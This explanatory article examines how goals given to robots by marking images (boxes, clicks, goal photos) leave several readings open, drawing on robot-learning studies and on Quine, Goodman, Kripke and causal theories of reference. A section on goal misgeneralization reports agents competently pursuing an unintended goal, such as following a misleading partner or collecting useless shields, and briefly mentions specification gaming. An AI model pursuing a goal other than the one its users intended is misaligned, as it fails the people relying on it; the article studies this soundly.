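# Ambiguity when AI goals are specified by pointing at images

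## What it means to give a goal by marking an image

Giving a goal by marking an image means using a picture to tell an AI system what to do, either instead of a sentence or alongside a short one. A person clicks on an object, draws a box round it, sketches an arrow, or supplies a photograph of the desired result. The practice has reached ordinary software. Dent (2026) reported in *Photoshop's new 'Markup' feature lets you draw on images* that Photoshop was getting a tool that lets users draw on an image to show what they want.

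Giving goals by marking images is most developed in robotics. Many recent robots run on a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and text into movements, and researchers have tried many kinds of visual marks with these models. *Continuous Conditioning of VLAs with Augmenting EMG and Visual Task Descriptors* (2026) surveys policies that take keypoints, rough curves sketched over the scene, masks (the set of pixels an object covers) and a person's gaze, which software first converts into a mask. *Topology-Informed Visual Prompting For Vision Language Action Policies* (2026) uses arrows, and *VP-VLA* (2026) uses boxes and crosshairs.

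A *mark* is anything a person or program adds to an image to indicate a target, and a *marked image* is the image together with its mark. A *goal image* instead shows the state of the world that the system should bring about, or the thing it should find. *DeicticVLA* (Yanagida, Aoki and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes a click or a box, which indicates a region in what the robot sees now, from a reference photograph or goal image, which describes an appearance or an outcome.

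People mark images because words are often bad at picking out one thing among many. In *Point What You Mean*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had a robot pick one bottle out of eight identical ones. A model given a careful verbal description succeeded in 43.3% of trials, and a model given a bare command and a box drawn on the image succeeded in 94.3%. Over six tasks, the averages were 32.4% and 92.5%. They conclude that the box "fully determines the target", which is close to right as a report on how well their robot works but doubtful as a claim about boxes in general.

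### A red box round a yellow mug

A user can give an AI a goal by drawing a red box around a yellow mug in an overhead photograph of a table and typing "fetch". In a very similar interface built by Yu and colleagues, the user draws a box on an overhead view and may add a phrase such as "pick up".

What should the robot bring? Each goal that is consistent with the marked image is a *reading* of it, and there are plenty:

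- **That spot on the table.** If somebody moves the mug before the arm gets there, the robot should bring whatever stands there now.
- **That individual mug.** The robot should follow it to wherever it went, and leave its twin from the same shop alone.
- **Any mug.** A blue one nearer the gripper would do.
- **Any yellow thing.** So would a lemon.
- **The handle.** This normally comes with the mug, so the reading matters only once the handle has broken off.
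- **The mug with its contents.** The coffee has to arrive too.
- **Whatever stands in a red box.** A spoon lying in a red tray would qualify.
- **A camera view that looks like this one.** A printed photograph of the scene, held under the lens, would satisfy it.

Most of these readings have an ordinary use, though some sound perverse. Someone collecting dishes to wash wants any mug, the mug's owner wants that particular one, and someone clearing space for a laptop cares about the spot. The word "fetch" rules out wiping the mug or steering around it, but leaves all eight readings open.

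### How a robot comes to take a goal as input

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. An ordinary policy, written π(action | observation), assigns a probability to each possible movement given what the camera shows. A *goal-conditioned policy*, written π(action | observation, goal), also takes a goal as input, so a robot can use a single trained network to fetch either the mug or the stapler. Murphy (2025) notes in *Reinforcement Learning* that some researchers call this a universal policy. In Yu and colleagues' robot, the goal input is the short command and the boxed photograph. The photograph dates from the start of the task and stays fixed while the live camera images change.

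Training such a policy by reward requires some test of success. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) defines a goal as a compact code that stands for the goal, paired with a function that measures progress towards it. The paper treats goals as constraints on states of the world. A constraint can be as tight as one exact image or as loose as "find a red object or a wooden one". The simplest test that Murphy gives is a reward of 1 when the state equals the goal and 0 otherwise. A softer test uses a network to turn both state and goal into lists of numbers, and rewards the robot for making the lists similar. Both tests already favour some readings of the image over others, since exact equality requires everything in the picture to match, down to the shadow of the mug, while the similarity test compares only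 what the network happened to encode.

Many robots learn by imitation, without any reward. People repeatedly steer the arm through a task, and training adjusts the network to make the demonstrator's actions probable given the observation and the goal. Yu and colleagues collected about two hours of demonstrations for each of twelve scenes. A language model that can process images drew most of the boxes. It used each recording and its written description to predict a box around the object in question, then transferred that box back to the first frame.

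Demonstrations with goals attached take a lot of work to collect, so *relabelling* is important. Suppose a robot arm was supposed to put a mug on a shelf but left it beside the sink. Relabelling treats the last frame of the recording as the goal, which turns a failed attempt at the shelf into a successful demonstration of how to reach the state in that frame. *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (2026) credits the idea to Kaelbling in 1993 and names Hindsight Experience Replay, from 2017, as its most common form. Relabelling is valid because the same motor commands would have moved the mug in the same way whatever the goal. A learner can then recompute the rewards under the new goal or imitate the recorded actions. *Autonomous Learning From Success and Failure* (2025) describes the imitation version, in which training raises the probability π(aₜ | sₜ, g′) of each recorded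 action aₜ in state sₜ under the relabelled goal g′. This training doesn't use the fact that the run missed its original goal.

Hindsight Experience Replay assumes a function that maps each state to the *unique* goal which that state achieves. But if the last frame shows a mug beside the sink, an arm folded to the left and a towel on the floor, the image alone doesn't determine which of these was the achievement.

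Vélez García, Cazorla and Pomares (2026), in *Goal Sets, Not Goal States*, take this problem head on. Their point is that reaching a state proves the robot can reach every set of states that contains it. They describe the world by D measured coordinates, such as the position of a cube or the angle of a joint, and add a query q, a string of D ones and zeros that declares which coordinates count. For a reference state g, the goal is then the set

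G(g, q) = { s′ : q ⊙ s′ = q ⊙ g },

that is, all states s′ that match g wherever q has a one. (The symbol ⊙ means multiplying coordinate by coordinate, which blanks out the rest.) Standard relabelling with full states sets every entry of q to one, so a robot that should put a cube in place must also reproduce the pose of its arm, the state of its gripper and all the velocities. Training on varied queries instead raised average success on simulated manipulation tasks from 24.5% to 55.0%. In a simple maze, where the state contained little besides the thing that mattered, it made practically no difference (47.2% against 47.5%).

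Ten coordinates allow 1,023 different queries about the same state, and a photograph contains far more than ten numbers. It also doesn't come with a q. Vélez García and colleagues observe that when a policy works from goal images, the representation and the training objective determine which differences count. A red box supplies part of the missing information by singling out a region, but it doesn't specify a property of the thing in that region.

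### Two questions

Disputes about marked images tend to run two questions together. One is which readings a marked image leaves open. The other is which of them a learner takes. For an image x with a mark m, the readings form a set:

R(x, m) = { g : goal g is consistent with x and m }.

The *target* is the reading that a trained system in fact pursues, and training makes the choice:

target = C(x, m; training), a member of R(x, m).

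Here "training" covers the data, the architecture, the objective and some luck. We can ask about R without considering any machine. C is a property of a particular machine, so two robots with different training histories can differ in C even when given the same image with a box drawn around a mug. A robot that brings the right mug every time has a dependable C, but its reliability doesn't change the size of R.

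Experiments by Yu and colleagues illustrate the difference. While training their policy, they randomly shifted the photograph and its box together, so that the box's position in the frame did not indicate where the object was. They also pasted pieces of unrelated pictures inside the box, so that the policy could not rely on familiar objects. Then they removed each measure in turn. Without the shifting, success at picking eggs from a tray that moved during the task fell from 80% to 20%, while success with unfamiliar objects hardly changed. Without the pasting, success at picking unfamiliar objects fell from 92.5% to 60%, but the policy still handled the moving tray well. The user drew the same kind of box throughout. Success rates do not reveal which target the robot was pursuing in failed trials, but the pattern is consistent with a policy that took the box to mean a place in the frame when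 trained without shifting, and tied it to familiar-looking objects when trained without pasting.

When a learner settles on the wrong reading, it is often because nothing in training counted against it. *Tied features* are features that always occur together in the training data, so the data cannot show which one was meant. If every boxed object was a yellow mug, then "mug" and "yellow thing" fit the boxes equally well. The learner then chooses between them by its *inductive bias*, meaning whatever makes it prefer one generalization over others that also fit the data. A *distinguishing case* is a situation in which two readings call for different behaviour, like a blue mug next to a lemon.

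Yanagida and colleagues encountered tied features in LIBERO, a simulated kitchen-table benchmark. In one group of tasks, the robot had to pick one of two identical black bowls. The bowls were arranged differently in each task, so the layout alone could identify the correct bowl, which the box was supposed to do. One model was trained on language instructions and drawn boxes together. Across all the familiar tasks, it succeeded in 94.0% of trials with boxes and no task description, and in 66% with neither. In new layouts designed not to reveal the target, drawing the box improved success by one or two percentage points. A second model had the same demonstrations and number of training steps, but learned from language alone before it saw any boxes. The box improved its success by 27.8 points when the objects had changed places and by 11.1 points when there were eight identical bowls. The two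 models performed about equally well on the familiar tasks.

### When the learner takes the wrong reading

*Goal misgeneralization* occurs when a system in a new situation competently pursues a goal that fitted its training but was not the one intended. The mug robot would show it by passing over a blue mug in a red box and skilfully bringing the lemon. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) requires that, in the new setting, the system has the capabilities needed for the intended goal but behaves in a way that fits some other goal instead. This definition does not require the system to represent a goal internally or want anything, only that an observer can describe its behaviour as solving a task well.

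In their main example, an agent must visit coloured spheres in the right order. During training, it learns to follow a partner that knows the order. The researchers then swap in a partner that visits the spheres in the wrong order. The agent still avoids obstacles, but it follows the new partner and keeps collecting penalties, even though it observes them. "Visit the spheres in order" and "follow the partner" had worked equally well as goals during training.

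An agent can learn the wrong goal even when two features are not perfectly tied in training. In another of their experiments, an agent gathered apples for reward and shields for protection against monsters. It trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were nearly always present. In longer episodes, it kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone, at the expense of apples, though shields had never earned it a reward. The training data contained information that could have separated the two goals, but agents with the wrong goal still did well enough in training.

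An incomplete instruction is different from a faulty one. *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022) draws a related contrast between goal misgeneralization and specification gaming, where the system exploits a poor choice of what to reward. Roughly, an instruction given by marking an image is faulty if the person boxed the wrong mug, because the intended goal is then not in R and no learner could be blamed for missing it. If R contains the intended goal along with seven others, the instruction is incomplete but not wrong. The same distinction applies to feedback during training. *more examples of goal misgeneralization* suggests asking how the people who rated the system's behaviour would have judged the alternative. If they would have approved when shown a lemon, the feedback itself was faulty. The post acknowledges that raters may disagree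 with one another and that the test is likely to get harder to apply as systems grow more complicated.

An agent can also fail because it is incompetent, rather than because it is pursuing a wrong goal. When Shah and colleagues turned the sphere agent's view upside down, for example, it got stuck near the top of the map. With robots, the two kinds of failure are hard to tell apart from outside, because a mug left on the table looks the same whether the robot misread the box or fumbled the grip. Qian, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-VIFO*, therefore tested seven robot models twice, once with questions about a visual cue and once by having them act on it. MolmoAct2 answered all four questions correctly for 16.6% of the cues and completed 33.5% of the tasks, while Action-Sketcher answered all four correctly for 1.9% of the cues and completed 61.2% of the tasks. So a correct answer about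 a cue is a poor guide to what the robot will do with it. A completed task is not firm proof of understanding either, since these tests also use LIBERO scenes, where Yanagida and colleagues found that the layout can reveal the task.

There are four main views on what, if anything, fixes the goal of a marked image:

- On the view that descends from the philosopher W. V. Quine, nothing in the mark does, and no further fact singles out one reading as the correct one.
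- Causal theorists answer that the mark connects with a real object, and that the object's own nature settles what else counts as the same kind of thing, whatever the person who drew the box believes about it.
- For those who stress shared purpose and convention, pointing at an example (even to define a word, as in ostensive definition) works only within an activity that both parties already understand, and that activity selects the reading.
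- The view closest to machine learning is that the learner's training fixes the goal, because data, objective and inductive bias together determine which reading the system will pursue.

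## The view that no mark fixes a single goal

The main arguments for this view come from Quine's work on words, Nelson Goodman's on predictions and Saul Kripke's on sums. None of them was about robots. Quine's argument is the most famous, but Goodman's is a bigger concern for robot builders.

### The linguist and the rabbit

Quine (1960), in *Word and Object*, imagines a linguist among people whose language nobody has translated. A rabbit runs past and somebody says "gavagai". The linguist asks "Gavagai?" in many situations and finds that people agree when a rabbit is there and disagree when none is. Quine accepts translating the one-word sentence "Gavagai" as a remark that a rabbit is there, but he denies that this settles what the *word* applies to.

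The word "gavagai" might apply to rabbits, to rabbit stages (brief slices of a rabbit's life), or to undetached rabbit parts, such as an ear still on its rabbit. Wherever there is a rabbit, there are also rabbit stages and rabbit parts, so people asked "Gavagai?" would say yes and no on the same occasions whichever they meant. Quine also suggests the single scattered object made up of all the world's rabbits, and the abstract property of rabbithood. His thesis, the indeterminacy of reference, is that no fact settles which of these the word refers to.

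Pointing more carefully doesn't remove the ambiguity, because anyone who points to a rabbit also points to a stage of its existence and to a part of it. Pointing at just the ear doesn't help, because the ear belongs to a rabbit, and a speaker whose word means "rabbit" will still say yes when asked whether the word applies.

Pointing twice looks more promising. The linguist points to the rabbit's ear, then to its foot, and asks whether this is the same gavagai as that. The answer should be yes if the word applies to rabbits and no if it applies to rabbit parts. Pointing at the rabbit twice, a minute apart, should rule out stages in the same way.

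But the linguist has to ask in the local language, so they must already have translated "same". *Ontological relativity* (2018), a set of lecture notes on Quine, illustrates this with the Turkish words *tavşan* (rabbit) and *aynı* (same). A speaker who agrees that this *tavşan* and that one are *aynı* has ruled out stages only if *aynı* means "the same". If it means something like "a stage of the same animal as", the speaker can correctly say yes about two different stages. To translate "same" first, the linguist would need the local equivalents of plurals, articles, pronouns and the verb "to be". Quine argues that the translations of all these depend on one another, so a change in one can make up for a change in another.

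A red box round a yellow mug also surrounds the current stage of the mug and all its undetached parts. A tighter box round the handle likewise surrounds the handle's current stage and parts. A user could also click on the mug in two frames of a video and tick a "same object" option. Tracking software often detects objects separately in each frame and links the detections with an identity number. One programmer might describe that number as the name of a lasting mug and another as a link between momentary stages of a mug, but the code would run identically under both descriptions.

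A robot that fetches mugs makes the same movements as one that fetches mug stages, so no case distinguishes them, and the choice between the two goals matters little in practice. By contrast, the eight readings of the red box call for different behaviour if the mug is moved or a lemon is put near the gripper.

Quine allows that pointing can help separate readings like those. According to the lecture notes, he thinks people can teach "red" by pointing at enough red things, provided the learner already tends to notice some features more than others. This involves only the usual difficulties of learning from examples. He also grants that an animal's conditioned responses reveal what it treats as similar. His argument concerns numerical identity, meaning whether two pointings picked out one thing or two. Whether the box means "mug" or "yellow thing" is a question about similarity, which is the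 subject of Goodman's argument.

### Pointing at one thing to indicate another

Pointing at a rabbit does not rule out rabbithood as the thing meant, even though nobody can point directly at an abstraction. People often point at one thing to indicate another, which Quine calls *deferred ostension*. The lecture notes give the example of pointing at a written "2" to refer to the number. A speaker could point at rabbits to refer to rabbithood in the same way.

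Deferred ostension causes more trouble for marked images than rabbit stages do, because the readings it adds call for different behaviour. A user might box an empty hook to ask for the mug that usually hangs there, or box a shelf label to ask for whatever the label describes. Every mark on a photograph involves some deferral, since the line surrounds pixels and the user wants a mug. Most of the eight readings of the red box assume that the learner makes this step from pixels to mug. A learner that doesn't is left with roughly the reading on which a similar-looking camera view would do.

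Quine later generalized his argument with what he called proxy functions. One such function pairs every object x with the rest of the world, W − {x}. Under this function, "the mug" refers to everything except the mug, and "is yellow" applies to the world minus any yellow thing. "The mug is yellow" is still true, and so is every other true sentence, if we reinterpret all the words consistently. Masks can be reinterpreted in a similar way. A mask usually has ones on the target and zeros elsewhere. If a programmer swaps the ones and zeros in both the drawing tool and the robot, the robot still brings the same mug.

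### Why linguists choose "rabbit"

Any working linguist would write down "rabbit", and Quine thinks they should. *Quine's indeterminacies* (2013) reproduces a passage from a 1968 lecture in which he explains the choice. The linguist follows a maxim that a short expression probably refers to an enduring, fairly uniform object that moves as a whole against a contrasting background. Quine grants that this is psychologically plausible and calls it "a very sensible imposition, and I would recommend no other". But he insists that the maxim is the linguist's own way of settling a question that the facts leave open.

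This concedes a lot in practice, because a robot builder would be happy with a sensible imposed interpretation as long as the robot and the user impose the same one. The philosopher Gareth Evans wanted more than a shared interpretation. *Gavagai again* (Williams, 2007) reports that Evans held that a correct account of a language should be simple and should take words to apply to things whose boundaries the speakers are sensitive to. On that view, "rabbit" would be the correct translation as well as the convenient one.

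Evans also argued that the strange translations fail once words combine. His example was a white rabbit, but a yellow mug works as well. If "mug" applies to undetached parts of mugs, we also have to say what "yellow" applies to.

- If it applies to all yellow things, a brown mug with a yellow handle counts as a yellow mug, because its handle is both yellow and a mug part.
- If it applies only to parts of yellow mugs, the phrase "yellow house" no longer works.
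- If it applies to parts of anything yellow, the brown mug is back, since the yellow handle is itself a yellow thing.

Jerry Fodor added a simpler case. An ear on a rabbit is an undetached part of both a rabbit and an ear. If "rabbit" and "ear" referred to such parts, "something is both a rabbit and an ear" would be true, and nobody would agree to that.

Williams defends Quine by working out the strange translations in detail. On his account, whether a part counts as white depends on which whole the context groups it into. A speck of a white ear counts as white when we're talking about the ear, but not when we're talking about the mostly black rabbit it belongs to. This answers Evans, but Fodor's sentence remains a serious problem for the reading of "rabbit" as applying to rabbit parts.

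The stage reading does better. It takes "A rabbit was running" to mean that at some past time there was a running rabbit stage. Counting looks harder, since a single rabbit that spends an hour in a hutch has infinitely many stages, but Williams handles this by counting stages of the same animal as one. He concludes that there is a strong initial case for indeterminacy between lasting rabbits and their stages. He adds that requiring a causal link between a word and its object would not be enough to remove this indeterminacy, because whatever is causally connected to a rabbit is typically connected to its stages and parts too. He relates this to the qua problem, the question of what makes pointing at a sample pick out one of the many kinds it belongs to.

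George (2014), in *Quine's Indeterminacy*, objects instead that Quine never manages to say what the relevant behaviour is. Many critics complain that Quine relies too heavily on observable behaviour, which George considers too mild a criticism. The linguist's data consist of people assenting to sentences or dissenting from them. Assent can't be an inner feeling of agreement, because Quine requires the data to be public. Quine once suggested identifying it with activity in muscle fibres, but people can't ordinarily observe one another's muscle fibres. George believes that Quine has no solution. Robot builders face a more modest version of this problem when a user gives a thumbs-up, which might mean that the robot brought the right mug or only that it didn't spill anything.

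### Goals that fit every image so far

In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast*, Goodman (1983) asks which past regularities we may expect to continue. His famous example is the invented colour word *grue*. An object is grue if it is green and somebody examines it before a chosen future time t, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before t. An object does not have to change colour to be grue.

Every emerald that people have examined so far is green. Every one is also grue, which means green if first examined before some future time t and blue otherwise. The same observations therefore fit both the regularity that all emeralds are green and the regularity that all are grue, even though the second leads us to expect that an emerald first examined after t will be blue rather than green.

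The date in the definition of "grue" doesn't show that the word is artificial, because whether a definition needs a date depends on which words we start with. Suppose we start with "grue" and "bleen", which applies to things that are blue if examined before t and green otherwise. Then the definition of "green" needs a date: a thing is green if it's grue and examined before t, or bleen and not examined before t. Goodman remarks, "Regularities are where you find them, and you can find them anywhere." For example, every word his audience had heard came before the final sentence of the lecture, but this gave them no reason to expect the same of every word they would ever hear.

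The same trick works for goals. Let g(x, m) be the object that the user wants, given an image x and a mark m. Now define a rival:

g\*(x, m) = g(x, m) if the image dates from before t, and the object nearest the box but outside it otherwise.

If all the training images date from before t, then g and g\* pick out the same object in every one, so any score that depends only on which object the robot should fetch in those images is the same for both. Many other goals also fit the training images. If the user will mark three more photographs, each showing ten objects, there are 10³ = 1,000 ways to assign an object to each photograph. All of them are compatible with everything the robot has seen, but only one is right for all three photographs.

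The dividing line can also be lighting rather than a date. If people took all the training photographs by day, the goal "bring the boxed object in daylight and the nearest object under a lamp" fits them perfectly. When Yu and colleagues trained their robot without pasting patches into the boxes, it had a mild form of this problem with unfamiliar objects.

Goodman calls a hypothesis projectible when it has some confirmed cases, no failures and some cases still to check, and when every conflicting hypothesis is overridden. He traces the advantage of "green" over "grue" to linguistic practice, meaning how people have in fact described the world and made predictions about it. "Green" has a long record of such use and "grue" has almost none. The emeralds alone give no reason to prefer either word. If this is right, a box also gives no reason to prefer the ordinary goal over g\*, and the preference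 has to come from whatever the user and the robot bring to interpreting the picture.

Goodman's argument concerns what a learner can justifiably infer from the examples. It is consistent with there being a correct answer. The next emerald will turn out green or blue, and the user still wants the mug.

### Kripke's sceptic

In a 1982 book, Kripke set out an argument that he found in Ludwig Wittgenstein's later work, and this one does threaten the correct answer. Verheggen, in *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40*, states the puzzle with a sum. Suppose I have only ever added numbers smaller than 57, and now I work out 68 + 57. I answer 125. A sceptic asks how I know that I didn't use "+" in the past to mean *quus*, where

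x quus y = x + y if x and y are both less than 57, and 5 otherwise.

If I meant quus, I should answer 5 in order to stay consistent with my past usage. All my earlier sums fit both functions.

The sceptic's example resembles the grue problem, with numbers in place of colours, but he wants to know what *made it true* that I meant plus. Miller, in *Kripke’s Wittgenstein’s Skepticism about Rules and Meaning*, observes that everybody takes the sceptic's conclusion to be that there is no such fact, although most of the arguments seem to be about what I can know or justify. The two may be connected because the sceptic lets us search through everything I ever did or that ever went through my mind. If even an all-knowing observer couldn't find the fact there, ignorance is no longer a good explanation for our failure to find it.

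Suppose a user has marked hundreds of photographs, none of which showed more than 56 objects, and today's photograph shows 60. The past boxes fit the rule "bring what is in the box", but they also fit the rule "bring what is in the box if there are fewer than 57 objects, and otherwise bring a spoon". The two rules give different instructions for today's photograph. The user may remember picturing a mug, but a mental picture is another image that can be read in more than one way. The user may also remember thinking "whatever is in the box", but a sceptic can then ask what "in" meant.

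The most natural answer is that the user was *disposed* to reject the spoon, and would have done so if asked. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* lists several problems with this answer. Dispositions are finite, but the rule covers more cases than anyone could get through in a lifetime. People also make systematic mistakes. If a tired user regularly accepts lemons at dusk, this account seems to make lemons correct at dusk. Finally, a rule determines what somebody *ought* to do, which is hard to derive from facts about what they would do.

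Kripke called this the most radical and original sceptical problem in philosophy so far. *Some oddities in Kripke's Wittgenstein on rules and private language* finds that strange, since he also compares it to the work of Quine, Goodman and Hume. Unlike Quine, who assumes from the start that only public behaviour matters, Kripke's sceptic lets us search the mind as well and claims that we'll find nothing there. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kripke's solution is that we may say somebody means plus when their answers agree with ours often enough. This solution relies on a community, and so leads towards the view that shared purpose and convention fix the goal.

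### Is there a right answer?

These arguments support two different conclusions: *underdetermination*, where there is a right answer but the evidence doesn't reveal it, and *indeterminacy*, where there is no right answer. For example, a photograph taken from the side underdetermines whether there is coffee in a mug, but the mug either contains coffee or doesn't.

George explains why Quine put reference in the second category. Quine thought that hypotheses about hidden facts of nature are true or false even if no observation could decide between them. But he thought that someone who says "gavagai refers to rabbits" is only choosing a translation manual that pairs "gavagai" with our word "rabbit", not describing a hidden fact. On this view, if another manual fits everyone's behaviour equally well, there is no further fact that could make either manual wrong.

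Even if the person who drew the box had a particular mug in mind, Quine would not accept that private intention as evidence. The lecture notes give two replies to someone who insists that they know what they meant. We can refuse to admit first-person evidence, or we can argue that people have to interpret their own past usage just as they would interpret a stranger's. On George's gentler account, it's trivial within a speaker's own language that "rabbit" refers to rabbits, and the indeterminacy appears only in translation. This doesn't help an engineer much, because turning a user's box into a robot's goal is a kind of translation.

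Even so, Quine's standards allow for facts about most of what users want. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Willard van Orman Quine* explains that he required a fact of the matter to involve some physical difference. He thought most claims about people's beliefs meet this test because they correspond to states of the nervous system, which show up in what people do or would do. It seems reasonable to treat wants the same way. An owner who wants her own mug would send back an identical one from the same shop. She has that disposition when she draws the box, even though the picture doesn't show it, so a robot choosing between "that individual mug" and "any mug" faces underdetermination. The same is true of g\*, since she would also send back whatever the robot brought from outside the box after time t.

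Sometimes there is also no fact about what the user wants. Quine thought that for some supposed beliefs, nothing in a person's nerves and no possible test of their behaviour would decide whether they held them. The same can be true of wants. Someone who draws a box around a mug in an image may never have considered whether the robot should still bring it if the handle comes off on the way, and may have no settled tendency either way. If the robot asks, the user will decide on the spot rather than report an earlier decision, so there was no correct answer for the robot to infer beforehand.

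Kripke's sceptic would reject this division, because it relies on dispositions to settle what the user wanted. But his argument applies equally to "bring me the mug on the left", and to the sums that the robot's programmer did while calibrating the arm, so it is no reason to type a sentence instead of drawing a box.

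## The view that causes and natural kinds fix the goal

Before Kripke published his puzzle about "plus" and "quus", he and Hilary Putnam had developed a much more hopeful account of meaning, the *causal theory of reference*. On this theory, somebody introduces a word for a sample, and the word then applies to everything with the same underlying nature, even if nobody knows what that nature is. Other speakers pick up the word from one another, so people who couldn't tell a tiger from a leopard can still talk about tigers. They can also be badly wrong about the things they name. Kripke thought that if cats turned out to be demons, we would have discovered that cats aren't animals, rather than that there are no cats.

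*Temporal Externalist Descriptivism on Natural Kind Terms*, by Iikawa and Sasaki, tests theories of reference on Putnam's Twin Earth thought experiment. Twin Earth is just like Earth, except that the liquid in its lakes is XYZ instead of H₂O. In the sixteenth century nobody on either planet could have told the two liquids apart, and people on both associated the same descriptions with the word "water". Putnam concludes that people on Earth nevertheless meant H₂O and people on Twin Earth meant XYZ, so the difference in meaning has to come from the samples around them.

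Suppose a worker at a recycling plant draws a box around a clear bottle in a photograph and types "collect these". The bottle is PET. A few bottles on the belt are PVC, which neither the worker nor the camera can tell from PET. If the theory carries over from words to marks, the goal is to collect PET bottles, and a robot that picks up a PVC bottle has made a mistake even if everyone watching is satisfied.

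On this theory, one reading could be correct because of a fact that need not be visible in the picture. The theory doesn't predict which reading a robot will pursue, since a robot with only a camera has to sort the bottles by how they look. The theory also requires a real sample, and some goal images don't have one. A photograph of a bottle is made by light reflected from a particular bottle, but a sketch may not be based on any real bottle.

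### One echidna, several kinds

Michael Devitt and Kim Sterelny, who were sympathetic to the causal theory, gave the best-known statement of its main difficulty. Someone points at an echidna and names its kind. The animal is an echidna, but it is also a monotreme (a mammal that lays eggs), a mammal and a vertebrate. Each of these kinds has an underlying nature, and the sample has all of them, so "whatever shares the sample's nature" doesn't yet pick out a kind. This is the qua problem. ("Qua" is Latin for "as".)

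Papic (2024), in *Why the qua Problem has not Been Dissolved*, notes that Sterelny originally raised the problem at three points, and it arises at all three for the red box. Causal contact doesn't determine whether the user picked out an individual or a kind, which individual it was (the mug or its handle, say), or which kind (mugs or yellow things). The plastic bottle raises the same problem because PET is also a polyester and a plastic, and the worker could sensibly want any of the three collected.

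Devitt and Sterelny answer with a *hybrid theory*, which adds a description to the causal contact. Someone who says "I name that animal species 'tiger'" has ruled out the stripes and the individual animal. The description doesn't have to single out tigers, because the sample determines which species is meant. Many marked images already pair a sample with a description. Typing "this mug" next to the box rules out the lemon and the bare spot on the table, but leaves open whether a different mug would do.

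On the hybrid theory, a mistaken description can again leave an instruction without a target. Suppose the user draws a box around a pencil pot and types "fetch this mug". The pot is not a mug, so the instruction has no target. On the purely causal theory, the robot should bring the pot, which is probably what the user wants. The hybrid theory also leaves open where the descriptions come from. If naming tigers requires the concept of an animal, somebody must have acquired that concept first, and if acquiring it took a further description, the same question arises about that description.

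### Is the problem an illusion?

Max Deutsch argued in 2021 that no description is needed. As Papic explains, Deutsch compares naming to a glass beaker breaking when someone pours hot acid into it. The glass breaks because the liquid is hot, and the acidity makes no difference. Causes generally work through some of their properties and not others, and nobody finds this puzzling. Suppose Adam meets a large, strange animal and says "I dub this an elephant". According to Deutsch, he was caused to speak by its being an elephant, not by its being loud, so "elephant" refers to elephants.

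Papic states the underlying test as a counterfactual. A property of the cause is relevant if the effect would not have happened without it. This test is useful for marked images. If the user would still have drawn the box round a blue mug, the original mug's yellowness was irrelevant, which rules out "any yellow thing" as the goal.

However, too many properties pass the test. The beaker also broke because the glass was thin. That is harmless because a breakage can have many causes, but a word needs one referent. Adam would have said nothing if the elephant had been microscopic or on the other side of the globe, so its size and location pass the test too, yet "elephant" doesn't mean "large thing near Adam". We often single out one cause, as when we blame a house fire on the candle and not on the oxygen, but Papic points out that this choice depends on our interests. The test's results also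 depend on what Adam had in mind. If he had set out to call the next animal he met an elephant, a mouse would have prompted the same word. Papic asks why, once intentions are among the relevant causes, their content shouldn't settle the reference, as it does in the hybrid theory.

A purely causal theorist could try ranking the relevant properties by how much they explain. Marion Godman, Antonella Mallozzi and David Papineau call a property *super-explanatory* if it accounts for many of the other properties that members of a kind share. Being a cat explains an animal's whiskers and hunting, while being a mammal explains much less, so "cat" would refer to cats. To name a wider kind, somebody would have to point at several species.

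This view handles the echidna well, but it seems to favour kinds that are too narrow. If the sample is a Siamese, its breed explains the blue eyes and dark ears as well as the whiskers. For the red box, the view would probably select that manufacturer's model of mug, which explains the glaze and the exact curve of the handle. A user who wanted any mug would get a robot that searched for another of the same model.

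Iikawa and Sasaki consider two more replies. One is that kinds form a single hierarchy and the speaker intends a particular level of it. They object, following earlier critics, that scientific kinds don't form a single hierarchy, since Newtonian fluids, for example, belong to the classifications of both physics and chemistry. The other is to accept *partial reference*. Newton's word "mass" can refer partly to each of two quantities that later physics distinguished, and still be a good word. But then sixteenth-century "water" referred partly to XYZ, so this reply means giving up the verdict about Twin Earth that made the causal theory attractive.

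They themselves propose that later theorists help determine what earlier speakers referred to. Applied to marked images, a user who had never thought about broken handles would settle what her box had meant all along by deciding when the robot asks. By Quine's standards, in contrast, there was no answer until she decided. Neither view helps the robot, because it has to act before she decides.

### Whether descriptions let the sceptic back in

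Douglas (2018), in *The Qua-Problem and Meaning Scepticism*, reports Martin Kusch's argument that the qua problem stops the causal theory from answering Kripke's sceptic, even though a causal chain is the sort of fact the sceptic asks for. Suppose somebody names a baby "Kripke", and the sceptic suggests that the name refers to *Kripnam*, who is Kripke before 2006 and Putnam afterwards. A causal theorist can reply that Putnam played no part in the naming. But the naming needs a description to settle whether the speaker named the whole person or only a stage of him, which is the qua problem. If the speaker thought "I am naming this individual", the sceptic can propose that "individual" meant *quindividual*, which applies to things that consist of one person's earlier stages and another person's later ones. The description needed to solve the qua problem is therefore open to the same sceptical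 doubt as the name.

Tracking software produces quindividuals by accident. When two mugs pass close together, the program sometimes reassigns one mug's identity number to the other and keeps reporting a single object under that number. Users regard this as an error, but the sceptic would ask why it counts as one.

Douglas replies that other speakers accept some uses of a word and reject others, and that which uses they accept depends on the word's causal history. They would reject any attempt to use "individual" for a quindividual, so the speaker's description is safe. This describes how speakers keep strange readings out of use, but Douglas grants that it doesn't give "individual" a definite meaning. It also relies on what people would accept in cases that haven't come up, and the sceptic had already challenged such appeals. Kusch therefore seems right that a hybrid theory doesn't refute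 the sceptic. But this is a weak reason to avoid descriptions, because the same sceptic raises doubts about addition too.

### Natural properties and Putnam's complaint

In papers from 1983 and 1984, David Lewis proposed a different kind of constraint on interpretation. He argued that some properties are objectively more *natural* than others, and that things sharing a natural property really are alike. The most natural properties are those of fundamental physics, such as mass and charge, and other properties are less natural the longer it takes to define them in those terms. On his view, a correct interpretation of somebody's words has to fit how they use them, but it should also assign meanings that are as natural as possible. More natural properties are therefore more *eligible* to be meant, so when two interpretations fit the use equally well, the one that assigns more natural meanings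 is correct.

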